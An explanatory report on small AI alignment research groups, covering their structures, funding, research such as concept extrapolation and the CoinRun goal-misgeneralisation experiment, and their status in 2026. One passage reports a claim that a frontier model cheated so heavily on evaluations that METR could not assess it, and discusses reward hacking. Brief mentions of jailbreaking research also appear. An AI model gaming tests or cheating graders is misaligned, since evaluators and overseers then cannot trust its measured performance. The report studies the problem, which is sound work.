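A reader of the launch announcement asked why Aligned AI was not a charity. Gorman replied that she used to ask Armstrong how alignment research would get into the AI systems people were building. He would say that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar developers would build it in, and she would ask, "But what about everybody else?" She said they founded the company in response to that question.

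Gorman's other reason was recruitment. Many talented people choose "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. She hoped some of them would join a company where they could both earn well and work on alignment.

Recruitment is a better argument for having shareholders than reaching more developers. A charity can also reach developers with a product, either by giving software away or by selling it and spending the income on its work. But it has no shares to offer its staff or sell to investors who hope for a return.

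The same reader wondered whether anyone would buy the product if governments didn't require it. Gorman compared it to bridge-design software, which engineers want because it helps keep their bridges from falling down, and argued that companies would likewise pay to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity. Another reader advised selling alignment in a package with help on bias and privacy, which companies already wanted, and the founders agreed. A third reader feared that immediate commercial problems would distract them from the dangers of more advanced AI. Two of their later tools dealt with gender bias, which lends some support to that concern.

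### What the legal form requires

The EA Forum's short reference page *Aligned AI* calls the company a benefit corporation. In American states that have this legal form, directors must consider the public, and this duty protects them if shareholders object that they gave up some profit for the public purpose. A charity, by contrast, has no owners to pay, and its trustees must use all its assets for its charitable purposes.

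Companies House's *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED (13798390)* lists Aligned AI as a private limited company, incorporated on 13 December 2021, with software publishing and development as its business. Britain has no separate type of company called a benefit corporation. By default, the directors of a British company must promote its success for the benefit of its shareholders, while taking account of employees, the community and the environment. A company can change these duties by writing a wider purpose into its articles of association, so how firmly Aligned AI's directors are bound to the public benefit depends on its articles.

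Weiss (2026) argues that AI companies with unusual structures could do most of what those structures are meant to allow, such as letting managers put the public interest first, as ordinary companies. Weiss adds that an unusual structure may put off investors and staff. If Weiss is right, Aligned AI gave up little by registering as an ordinary company, but the "benefit" label is also weak evidence of how it would behave.

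### What did the training examples mean?

Suppose engineers train an image classifier on photographs of faces, with HAPPY written across every smiling face and SAD across all the others. The classifier learns to sort them perfectly, but it could be relying on either the expression or the word, and these conflict when it receives a smiling face marked SAD.

The training data doesn't show how to label this picture, because a program that looks at faces and one that reads words would give the same labels to every earlier example. An ordinary neural network might well use the word, which is more prominent than the expression. That would be a mistake if the engineers wanted to detect emotions, but correct if they wanted to extract text.

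In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for when the features on which someone built a goal no longer hold together. Similarly, in physics, the concept of energy changed with relativity, but the new concept clearly continues the old one. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines concept extrapolation as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. Value extrapolation does this for human values, so that an AI applies them correctly in unfamiliar situations.

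Aligned AI's method begins with a collection of new, unlabelled images in which the two features sometimes disagree. The algorithm looks for different rules that all fit the original labels:

| Image | Label in training | If faces matter | If words matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, HAPPY | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| Not smiling, SAD | Sad | Sad | Sad |
| Smiling, SAD | None | Happy | Sad |
| Not smiling, HAPPY | None | Sad | Happy |

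The AI can then show a person one of the mixed images and ask for the right label. The answer shows which rule is correct, so the person doesn't have to label every difficult image. If nobody is available to ask, the AI can act cautiously and try to satisfy both rules.

Finding the right rules to choose between is harder. Even in this small example, two more rules fit the labels. An image might count as happy only if both features are present, or it might count as happy if either is. Three features that always coincided in training would give eight combinations, six of them unlabelled, and therefore 2⁶ = 64 possible rules, too many to decide among with one question.

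Armstrong answers that the new data show which distinctions matter. On AXRP, he gave the example of images with one handwritten digit above another, always two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but any single curve of either digit would be enough to tell the two kinds of image apart. If the algorithm is then given many images with a zero above a one, it should separate the upper digit from the lower. If it is instead given images with the halves of a digit swapped, it should separate the halves. Armstrong acknowledged that settling on exactly two rules reflects a human judgement about which features are important.

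### A test with faces

In 2022 Aligned AI published a set of such face images, called HappyFaces, as a public test. A program has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without any labels on the mixed images. A program that learned only to read words, and used that for both classifiers, would get all the words and half the expressions right, an average of 75 per cent, so only a higher score is evidence that a program has learned both.

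The test is hardest when mixed images are rare. An earlier method, DivDis, trains one model to make several sets of predictions. As Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, describe it, DivDis penalises mutual information between these sets on the unlabelled data. Mutual information measures how much one set reveals about another. If each of the two expressions and each of the two words appears on half the images, and a fraction m of the images are mixed, the mutual information between expressions and words is

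I = 1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m)

When half the images are mixed, I is 0, so DivDis does not penalise the correct pair of classifiers. It does penalise that pair when only a tenth are mixed, because the word still predicts the face fairly well and I is about 0.53 bits. This helps explain why DivDis works best when about half the images are mixed. Aligned AI reported 92.5 per cent for its own method with a tenth mixed, and an average of about 90 per cent across proportions from zero to 30 per cent.

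One reader objected that HappyFaces had more to do with sorting images into groups than with coping with the unfamiliar. A program could divide the new images into four clusters, use the labels to identify two of them, and try the two opposite ways of labelling the rest. The reader didn't expect this crude method to win, but the objection has some force, because the algorithm receives a collection of new images before it has to decide, whereas a deployed AI may have to act on the first one. Aligned AI said its eventual aim was to detect the ambiguity from a single image.

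### The CoinRun experiment

Armstrong told AXRP that the company started with images to get practical experience that could inform the theory. It then moved on to agents. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and must reach a coin while avoiding lava and monsters. If the coin is always at the far right during training, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earn the same reward.

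Di Langosco, Koch and colleagues had already used the game to study this ambiguity in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). When they moved the coin, their agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, with the coin always on the right. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. For comparison, they had a baseline agent choose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

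A third agent used the company's algorithm, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). After the initial training, it explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and saved images from the first 50 time steps. ACE compared these images with situations from training that had or had not brought a reward, and produced two candidate goals, to reach the right-hand end or to reach the coin. A person could look at an image typical of each goal and pick the correct one, which gave the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained on the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the reward.

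A fourth, "prudent" agent had no help from a person and maximised the average of the two goals. If each goal is worth one point, reaching only the coin or only the end scores a half, and reaching both scores one. This gives the agent a reason to look for the coin even though it has not been told which goal is right.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
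| Random moves to the right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| ACE, prudent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

With 50,000 test levels, chance variation between levels would normally change a score by less than half a percentage point, so it does not explain the differences. The agents' behaviour also supports the result. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

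The paper's subtitle nevertheless overstates the result by calling it "solving" goal misgeneralisation, since the best agent still missed the coin in 28 per cent of levels. Armstrong and colleagues give no score for the trained agent on ordinary levels, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from playing badly. Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had extra practice on the new levels. This was only one two-thousandth as long as the original training, but the comparison would have been fairer if the standard agent had also practised there with its old goal.

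The 59 per cent was the score of the paper's own standard agent, although Kahn (2023) presented it in *Fortune* as the score of the previous best software. The paper includes no test of any rival method for overcoming misgeneralisation. Other researchers cannot reproduce the result from the paper alone because ACE is proprietary, and the paper describes the algorithm's inputs and outputs but not how it finds the two goals. Gorman told Kahn that a patent was pending.

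This particular game also had a simpler remedy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over just the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. But designers can vary the training data in this way only if they foresee which features that occur together in training will later occur separately. ACE was meant for changes that nobody had foreseen, though it needed examples of the new situation. A self-driving car that meets a kind of hazard for the first time can't wait for 50 examples. Armstrong told Kahn that about 25 levels already gave good progress and that the aim was to need none.

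### Wrong goals in later systems

People have since reported related behaviour in much more capable AI. In a 2026 forum discussion of how AI systems generalise values, one participant wrote that the evaluation group METR had failed to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. The participant took this as a sign that such models aim to succeed at the task in the narrowest sense.

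This resembles CoinRun, since passing a test and doing the work properly usually go together during training, but the cause may be different. In CoinRun, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. If a grader rewards successful cheating, "pass the test" fits the training data better than "do the work", so an algorithm that keeps only the rules that fit perfectly would discard the goal its designers wanted.

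Armstrong had considered a similar problem in the AXRP interview, that of an AI that learns from videos of happy people. The goal that best fits its data is to produce more such videos, and filling the universe with them would be a disaster. But an AI with a good model of the world could easily also infer that the videos show real people who are sometimes happy. This explanation fits the data slightly less well, but far better than one based on stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If researchers could rule out the first goal, the next best might be close to what they wanted. Armstrong called this a strong belief that he had not proved. The CoinRun experiment did not test it, because both candidate goals there fitted the training rewards perfectly.

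### "Almost sufficient" for alignment?

In a question-and-answer session after the launch, Armstrong repeated the founders' belief that solving value extrapolation is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment". The case for "necessary" is fairly strong, because a powerful AI will encounter or create situations that no training data cover, and nobody has defined words such as "flourishing" precisely enough to apply in all of them. The case for "almost sufficient" is that an AI able to extend values correctly could work from incomplete and imperfect human data, which would make other safety approaches that partly fail today workable.

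A reader who had followed Armstrong's work for years complained that the announcement did not explain what was new. The reader would have supported someone with good ideas who wanted to turn them into a business, but objected to the suggestion that Armstrong now knew how to build aligned AI using an idea that people had been disputing for years.

Armstrong replied that the problem felt central to alignment in a way that others had not, so a single error would not make progress on it worthless. He also said that he and his colleagues had produced some of the key concepts, which suggested the problem was ready for more progress. These are reasons to work on value extrapolation, but neither is a new result, so the reader's complaint was fair at the time.

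Another reader thought the idea was the same as Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI does what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Armstrong's answer was more convincing. Yudkowsky's proposal derives values from an idealised person, as QACI also does in its own way. Value extrapolation instead carries features and concepts from one model of the world to another, and researchers can begin work on it without any theory of human psychology. The face classifier, for example, needs no theory of what an ideal person would want.

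When asked how anyone would know the problem was solved, Armstrong first said they would have to understand how the algorithm works internally and prove theorems about it. He later gave a longer list of evidence, including success in every case that people can fully test, good theoretical models of extreme cases, and failed attempts to break the method. He agreed with the questioner that little of this was new.

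By September 2022 he sounded more cautious. He told AXRP that no theory shows concept extrapolation to be either possible or impossible. His own mathematical version was so general that he could easily construct examples where it worked and examples where it failed, and he considered the matter "far more an experimental question than it is a theoretical one". He had also said that value extrapolation included almost all his earlier ideas. Such a broad definition makes it more plausible that solving value extrapolation would almost solve alignment, but it also makes the claim less informative about how to do so. HappyFaces and CoinRun later gave the critics something specific to assess, though they covered only the narrow case of two goals that the new data could separate.

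### Papers, tools and sales

The company's known output includes little pure theory. EnSpire Oxford's *Dr Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI* lists ACE, EquitAI and ClassifAI as methods that became products. The London Futurists podcast page *Aligning AI, before it's too late* adds faAIr, which measures gender bias in language models, and describes EquitAI as a tool for reducing such bias in generative AI.

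| Kind of work | Output |
|---|---|
| Theory | Introductory paper on concept extrapolation, with university co-authors (2023) |
| Applied research | HappyFaces (2022); the CoinRun paper (2023); a test of ACE on detecting toxic language |
| Tools and products | ACE, EquitAI, ClassifAI, faAIr |
| Policy | Article on manipulation and the EU's AI Act (2023) |

Aligned AI ran experiments with the ACE algorithm, which it also hoped to license or sell. The policy article, listed on the OECD's author page for Stuart Armstrong, had the same four authors as the theory paper.

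The only evidence that Aligned AI had customers comes from its founders. Armstrong said his most satisfying moment in business was "making a product from an idea and selling it", which implies at least one sale. Lev-Ram (2023), in *Meet Rebecca Gorman, whose company, Aligned AI, is trying to match up*, quotes Gorman as saying the company had more sales inquiries than it could handle. Those inquiries may not have led to sales, and neither founder gave a revenue figure.

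### Money, staff and present status

Gorman said in EnSpire Oxford's *Rebecca Gorman, co-founder of Aligned AI* that the company's money had come from "bootstrapping and angel investments", meaning the founders' own resources and investments from wealthy individuals, and that no grants had helped. Armstrong mentioned early funding rounds and an application for British research tax credits.

The largest known investment is an angel round of $730,000 in 2023, which Kahn reported as valuing the company at $24 million. That was close to the $713,000 in grants announced for Orthogonal the same year. The $24 million was the implied price of all the shares, not money the company could spend. If the investors bought ordinary new shares and the valuation included their money, they received about 3 per cent of the company:

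$730,000 ÷ $24,000,000 ≈ 0.03

*Aligned AI Company*, a page in the business directory femtech.health, lists an investment of 146,000 in 2022, without a currency, and a staff of one to ten. Such directories are often unreliable, but the size is plausible. Gorman was chief executive and Armstrong chief technology officer. Oliver Daniels-Koch helped answer questions at the launch, and Gorman later mentioned recruiting Sophia Metz, the founder of another business. Only Armstrong and Gorman gave Aligned AI as their affiliation on the CoinRun paper. The other three authors, including Daniels-Koch, listed universities or another company, so the research team was probably smaller than the author list suggests.

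In spring 2024 Companies House listed Aligned AI as active, with accounts filed for 2022 and those for 2023 due by the end of September. In November 2025, two years after its angel round, the company was still posting on Bluesky, where it shared commentary on OpenAI's finances. It is unclear how many people it employed by then or whether its products were bringing in money.

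## Who paid for these groups, and which of them lasted?

Aligned AI's founders and investors funded it. The other four groups relied on a few charitable funds, one British government agency and some contracts. None of the five has announced that it closed, but at the end of 2026 only CORAL had both new theorems from that autumn and known funding for 2027.

### Small grants and slow rounds

The LTFF had supported Manheim, Kosoy, Altair and Leake, the four founders who lived on grants. Individuals and organisations anywhere in the world could apply. EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* advertised grants of $1,000 to $500,000. EA Funds counts more than 820 LTFF grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million. The average grant was therefore roughly $42,000, less than six months' income at Wentworth's $90,000 a year.

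Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund had a good chance of getting a grant, but the timetable was less dependable. Bergal and colleagues reported that the fund accepted 37 per cent of all applications between January 2022 and April 2023, and half of those that passed an initial screening. In 2021 EA Funds replaced fixed rounds with year-round applications and aimed to decide most of them within 21 days. By early 2025 the Long-Term Future Fund was again holding a round, with a February deadline and decisions promised by the end of March.

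The Long-Term Future Fund is closing. According to its *Closing the LTFF*, up to three-quarters of its remaining money will go mainly through Lightcone Commons, the platform Habryka launched, and the rest will go to the new Transformative AI Fund, whose grants are typically below $150,000. Lightcone Commons expects to pay out $15 million to $25 million in its first round and plans another round about every three months.

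The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave larger sums, usually for an organisation's general costs, but took much longer. In its 2025 round, twelve recommenders estimated how useful each extra dollar would be to each applicant. The donor, Jaan Tallinn, decided how far to defer to each recommender, and software combined these judgements into a list of grants, which Tallinn could still adjust. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in total, including $140,000 for CORAL and $82,000 for ALTER. CORAL had recently spent about $400,000 a year, so its grant would cover about four months.

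The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimates that a round takes six to eight months from announcement to results. Its main 2026 round closed on 22 April, and it expected to announce its recommendations in September. If the 2027 round keeps to the same calendar, a group that missed the 2026 deadline will wait about 17 months for an answer.

Speculation grants partly fill this gap. About 40 people, whom SFF calls speculators, have budgets that add up to roughly $20 million, and one of them can approve a grant within a week. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) explains that this money is an advance on the main round. If a group has already received Y and the round recommends Z, it later gets

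max(0, Z − Y)

CORAL had received $50,000 of its $140,000 in advance, so it could expect another $90,000. ALTER had already received $60,000 of its $82,000, and SFF offered the other $22,000 only as a matching pledge, which it pays when other donors contribute. A group whose advance is larger than its recommendation keeps the difference.

Speculators also have a good deal of control over which applications the recommenders consider. More than 95 per cent of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had first received a speculation grant. A small group therefore needs to convince one speculator before the recommenders are likely to consider it.

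Manifund, the site where Kosoy's appeal for a third researcher failed, has a quicker scheme for new projects. It gives experts called regrantors budgets of $100,000 or more, and each can decide alone which projects to fund. According to Manifund (2025), grants are typically $5,000 to $50,000, and the money sometimes arrives in less than a week. But the scheme is small, and its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025 (Manifund, 2026).

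### Public money, contracts and a very large donor

ARIA offered theorists more time, with projects lasting up to two years. Its *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) invited proposals of up to three pages for projects costing £10,000 to £500,000. Individuals, charities, companies and universities could apply. Applications to the first round closed on 11 February 2025, and ARIA planned to announce its decisions on 7 March. It initially wanted to fund about ten projects but now lists 15, all marked as active, including Dovetail, CORAL and Timaeus.

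Even the largest seed would not support a big group. Spread over two years, it provides £250,000 a year, enough for four full-time fellows at Dovetail's 2026 rate, with nothing left for leaders or overheads. Most projects also had to do most of their work in the UK, though ARIA could make an exception for a compelling project abroad, which presumably helped CORAL. ARIA would not fund anyone who wanted exclusive rights to the results, so Aligned AI could not have used a seed to develop ACE as a proprietary product.

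Kosoy had earlier worked for ARIA under contract, through ALTER, in the *Safeguarded AI* programme. ARIA gives the programme's theory teams the common task of defining languages in which people, and eventually AI systems, can write world models, safety specifications and proofs. Applicants for seeds, by contrast, could propose whatever they most wanted to do within a broad subject. ARIA now marks the ALTER project as closed, so, like the RAND contract, it did not become a permanent source of income.

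Coefficient Giving has far more money than the other funders. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It has also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety.

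Coefficient Giving has funded both ALTER and CORAL, but its recent growth favours larger plans. It encourages existing grantees to propose bigger budgets for salaries and computing. A group of two or three theorists could use the salary money but has little need for more computing.

### The FTX collapse

When ALTER was starting, the FTX Future Fund looked like the field's most generous new donor. It opened in February 2022, supported individuals, charities and companies, and gave regrantors their own budgets. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, the day after the fund's staff resigned. People waiting for grants lost them, and those who already had the money faced the possibility that FTX's creditors would want it back.

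Among the five groups, only ALTER is known to have been hurt by FTX's collapse. Orthogonal and Dovetail did not yet exist, and Aligned AI's founders say they had no grants. ALTER eventually returned most of its FTX grant, which it could afford to do because its SFF grant that year was larger and partly intended as a reserve. If FTX had been its only donor, ALTER might well have closed in its first year as a registered association.

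### Where the five groups stand

| Group | First money | Largest known funder | Most staff | Last dated output | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTER | FTX Future Fund and SFF, 2022 | SFF, about $500,000 including pledges | At least 3 | Work on an AI standard, mid-2026 | Active, mainly in policy |
| CORAL | Lightspeed Grants, 2023, through ALTER | Lightspeed, up to $316,900; ARIA may have given more | 3 researchers | Paper, October 2026 | Active, with money until about the end of 2027 |
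| Dovetail | LTFF, $60,000 to Altair, 2024 | Probably ARIA, up to £500,000 | At least 9, counting fellows | Paper, February 2026 | On ARIA's active list; later funding unknown |
| Orthogonal | LTFF, $30,000 to Leake, 2023 | Lightspeed, $438,000 | Unknown; 3 fellows and 3 mentors in 2023 | Posts, 2023 | Quiet |
| Aligned AI | Founders and private investors, by 2022 | Investors, $730,000 in 2023 | Between 1 and 10 | Research, 2023; social media posts, November 2025 | Unclear |

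Dovetail began with a grant to one person and grew to at least nine people, though most were fellows on short appointments. CORAL formed after a split and has since lost a researcher it has not found the money to replace. ALTER survived by focusing on a different subject. Orthogonal stopped giving public updates. Aligned AI has no known research after 2023, although the company continued to operate.

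ALTER and CORAL are the remains of one group that split, not two separate survivors, and ALTER still employs CORAL's leader. ALTER has survived under its original name, but CORAL is the more relevant of the two to agency research.

A more recent group, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), was also still raising money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $244,000 for AFFINE's two projects in 2025 and listed another $203,000 for its technical research in 2026.

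SFF also supported individuals' research. In 2025 it recommended $258,000 for Wentworth's work and $593,000 for a research programme under Sam Eisenstat, formerly of MIRI, both well above CORAL's $140,000. Existing charities received the money, so neither researcher had to create one. Eisenstat has since joined Resolution, so it is hard to say whether his programme lasted.

### Why did Timaeus grow so much more?

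Timaeus is a useful comparison because it also began with little money and a heavy focus on mathematics. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) says it was originally a six-month project. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 in August 2023, and SFF added $455,000 that autumn. Coefficient Giving gave it about $2 million and $1.5 million in two grants in 2025. The smaller grant is probably the $1,557,000 for operating expenses listed in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution with members of the alignment team at Britain's AI Security Institute.

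Coefficient Giving confirms that it approved $160 million for Resolution, its largest AI safety grant. That is 400 times CORAL's recent annual spending. According to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation.

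First-year funding does not explain why Timaeus, Orthogonal and Aligned AI fared differently. Timaeus succeeded despite raising the least of the three, $599,700 in 2023. Orthogonal received two large grants that year totalling $713,000, and Longterm Wiki's *General Support* also lists $55,000 from SFF to Orthogonal that July. Aligned AI's investors put in $730,000.

Its subject was different. Timaeus set out to study neural networks with singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to explain how models learn when many settings of their parameters produce the same behaviour. In simplified form, the theory predicts that a learner with n examples will favour the solution for which this quantity is smallest:

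n × L + λ × log n

L is the average error and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose one solution's error is 0.001 lower than another's, but its λ is 100 instead of 20. With 10,000 examples, the lower error counts for only 10 in its favour and the extra complexity for about 740 against it, so the learner favours the simpler solution. With two million examples, the figures are 2,000 and about 1,160, so the learner favours the more complex one. The calculation assumes an idealised learner, but researchers can watch a real network train and look for similar changes.

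That gave Timaeus a kind of evidence that most agency research lacks. Resolution describes its work as one of the few attempts in alignment to connect pure theory with practical applications in models with billions of parameters. A funder who couldn't follow the mathematics could still ask whether it had helped to explain a network. CORAL can show that its theorems are correct, but that doesn't show that they apply to any existing AI.

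Manifund thinks that public comments from two early supporters, its regrantors Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, probably helped Timaeus raise more from SFF. Orthogonal was much more cautious about publicity.

Timing mattered at least as much. By mid-2026 AI systems could do useful mathematics, and Coefficient Giving was looking for ambitious organisations to fund. Resolution's founders proposed to automate much of alignment research, combining theory with experiments in a team of 40 to 80 people within two years. They argued that small theory nonprofits had not yet changed how companies build their most capable models, and would struggle to do so in the next two or three years. A large group could share the costs of engineering, computing and the security that AI companies might demand before giving it access to their best models. Timaeus already had researchers who could help carry out this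 plan, whereas there was no dated evidence of research at Orthogonal for more than two years.

Manifund makes a bolder claim for the first donors. It assigns Timaeus 20 per cent of the credit for Resolution's grant, or $32 million, and divides this by the 2023 total:

$32,000,000 ÷ $599,700 ≈ 53

Manifund calculates that the regrantors' $143,000 would now be "worth" $7.6 million if donations worked like shares. The 20 per cent figure is a guess, as Manifund admits, and counting only the $108 million base would reduce the multiple to 36. More importantly, the calculation measures what a later funder was willing to pay rather than what the research achieved. Manifund was also using it to raise money for more regrants.

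Agency research has benefited from the grant anyway. Gillen announced a team at Resolution that includes former MIRI researchers and is working on concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to outside researchers. But it acknowledges that it may compete with other new organisations for experienced people, and agency research has few of them.

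### Does having more funders help?

Some groups may have lasted because they had more sources of money. CORAL drew on five sources in a single year and later gained two more, and SFF's support kept ALTER going through the FTX bankruptcy. Orthogonal's known grants all came in one year from two programmes, SFF and Lightspeed, and Tallinn was the largest funder of both, according to SFF.

Dovetail is a clear exception, because it grew while relying first on the LTFF and then on ARIA. Resolution is starting with only one funder. Causation may also run the other way, since a group that lasts longer has more time to find donors.

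The funders are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. The LTFF received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF, according to EA Funds' *July 2021* (2021). Tallinn is also paying into Lightcone Commons, alongside Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune finances much of Coefficient Giving. David Dalrymple, who directed ARIA's seed programme, is one of SFF's speculators. If one of these people loses interest in agency research, a group could lose support from several funders at once.

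Having several possible donors can delay funding, because each may wait for another to pay. Manifund calls this "funder chicken". It may have contributed to the failure of CORAL's appeal, but there is no direct evidence, and donors may instead have preferred other projects.

### Do funders support what they can judge?

Timaeus is the strongest evidence for this explanation, and ALTER also supports it. One SFF evaluator found organisations with several priorities harder to assess, and ALTER's later grants were for AI policy alone. CORAL was funded by ARIA, which specifically wanted mathematics and was willing to judge a proposal by its ideas. CORAL could also cite theorems that other mathematicians had checked.

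Orthogonal is harder to explain this way. SFF and Lightspeed supported it generously within months of its launch, when it had little more than an ambitious proposal. Dovetail also had no research paper when it won its ARIA money. Funders were evidently willing to fund ideas they couldn't fully evaluate. A lack of results might matter more when a group asks for its next grant, but it is unclear whether Orthogonal ever asked for one.

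A group's funding also depends on who evaluates it. All $82,000 of ALTER's 2025 recommendation came from the three people on SFF's "Freedom Track", which looks for ways to prevent concentrations of power. The six main recommenders gave it nothing. CORAL got $47,000 from the main group, $71,000 from the Freedom Track and the rest from an average of everyone's judgements. ALTER had received nothing the year before, and might have received nothing again if different people had been on the Freedom Track.

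### What if everything depends on the founder?

Orthogonal fits this explanation best. It organised its work around Leake's proposal, and no one else is known to have continued it. Dovetail supports the explanation by contrast. Harwood joined Altair as a second leader, and ARIA made its award to Harwood, who may have been helped by living in Britain. Timaeus had several senior people, four of whom joined Resolution's founding team.

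But CORAL and ALTER depended just as heavily on Kosoy and Manheim, and both lasted. Aligned AI had two founders and still produced no known research after 2023. A group that depends on one person is fragile, but it may last for years. For a group of two or three researchers, the founder's decision to carry on may explain survival better than any feature of the organisation.

Coordinal Research, a startup outside agency research, faced all three pressures. It was building a platform on which AI systems would run safety experiments. In the startup's postmortem, its founder describes raising $125,000 in 2025, parting from two co-founders within about four months, and burning out in early 2026. The founder writes that there was effectively "one big funder" for nonprofit work of this kind. Talks with Coefficient Giving began in December 2025. The following April, Coefficient Giving turned down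 a $1 million budget, saying the founder had too little research experience.

By then, Coordinal's system had raised its average score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, from 0.547 to 1.624 in a month, at a cost of about $30,000 in computing. So evidence that a funder can check does not guarantee a grant. The founder thought these results came six to ten months too late, after a long effort on an app that a friend couldn't work out how to use.

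The postmortem also suggests that small grants "may be net-negative" if they keep a project going but are too small to fund its work. This was true of Coordinal, which spent more than half its money on computing and contractors. It applies less to theorists, who can sometimes do useful work on a small grant. Altair's $60,000 kept Dovetail's first fellowship going for months, though partly because Altair took no salary from it.

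Coordinal's founder now wonders whether independent funding and a loose affiliation with an existing organisation would have been better than creating a new one. Wentworth had a similar arrangement in 2025, and SFF recommended nearly twice as much money for it as for CORAL.

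## Did the organisational form change the research?

It is hard to tell whether founding an organisation changes the research. The founder might move to a different subject, or produce more or less than before. The work might appear in a different form, such as refereed papers or products instead of forum posts. More people might also contribute, but this is the weakest evidence that the organisational form mattered, because any grant large enough to pay assistants would have brought them in.

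### Counting the outputs

A simple test is to count a researcher's output over equal periods before and after the founding. Kosoy, Armstrong and Wentworth all post on LessWrong, which dates every post. The counts below cover Kosoy's 20 posts between July 2021 and April 2025, Armstrong's 20 between August 2021 and January 2022, and Wentworth's posts as johnswentworth between 9 October 2024 and 10 April 2025. A post that only links to a new paper counts as a paper. The sorting relies largely on titles, so another reader might classify a few essays differently.

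Kosoy joined an organisation in stages, so her research has two dividing dates. These are 19 April 2022, when she advertised for a mathematician to work on her agenda, and the start of 2024, the year she joined ALTER's payroll. Armstrong's dividing date is 13 December 2021, when Aligned AI was incorporated.

| Researcher and period | Research posts | Papers | Recruiting and teaching | Strategy and other | Total |
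|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, 9 months before 19 April 2022 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Kosoy, 9 months from that date | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Kosoy, 22 September 2022 to 31 December 2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Kosoy, 1 January 2024 to 10 April 2025 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Armstrong, 5 weeks before 13 December 2021 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Armstrong, 5 weeks after that date | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
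| Kosoy, 9 October 2024 to 10 April 2025 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Wentworth, the same period | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

At first sight, hiring seems to have stopped Kosoy's research. She published three research posts in the nine months before the advert and none in the nine months after it, when both her posts were about recruitment. But the three earlier posts were a single theory and its proofs, published within two minutes of each other. Over the whole 45 months she released research on only five separate days, or about once every nine months. If such releases were equally likely at any time, the chance of seeing none in a given nine months would be

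e^(−9 × 5/45) ≈ 0.37

So the gap could easily be an accident of timing.

Kosoy's research changed form around 2024. She released two pieces in each period, but the first two were long forum posts and the other two were papers. The change lasted, as she published another paper later in 2025 and one with Pathak in October 2026.

Armstrong's five weeks on each side are too short to show much, especially as the second period included Christmas. Counting posts can also mislead because their lengths vary. LessWrong estimates that all 20 of his would take about an hour to read, while Kosoy's three from November 2021 would take 88 minutes. Reading time does not measure the quality of the ideas.

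### Did the founders change subject?

Armstrong had moved towards his company's subject before the company existed. At least six of his 20 posts have titles about value extrapolation, "splintering" or image classifiers. On 8 December 2021, five days before Aligned AI was incorporated, he published one about finding several possible "ground truths" in CoinRun and image classification, the two problems in the company's best-known experiments. He may already have been preparing for the company when he wrote the post, but running the company cannot have given him the idea.

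Armstrong's output became more varied afterwards. Besides the products, it included two posts written with Gorman, both listed on the forum page for his *Aligned AI AMA* (2022). The first was about protecting ChatGPT from jailbreaking (getting a chatbot to break its own rules), and the later one was about misbehaviour in GPT-4o. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, includes a separate paper on jailbreaking led by Armstrong and one led by Oliver Daniels about ACE, the company's algorithm. The founders therefore kept doing research after the 2023 CoinRun paper, although these titles do not show who paid for the later work.

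For Altair, the most obvious early change was the name. In an undated comment (*All of Alex_Altair's Comments + Replies*), he corrected a review that had listed his work as "Altair agent foundations". He wrote that he was now calling it "Dovetail research", though this was "not publicly written anywhere yet". The 2025 review by Arb Research also names Harwood and three others on Dovetail's list of contributors.

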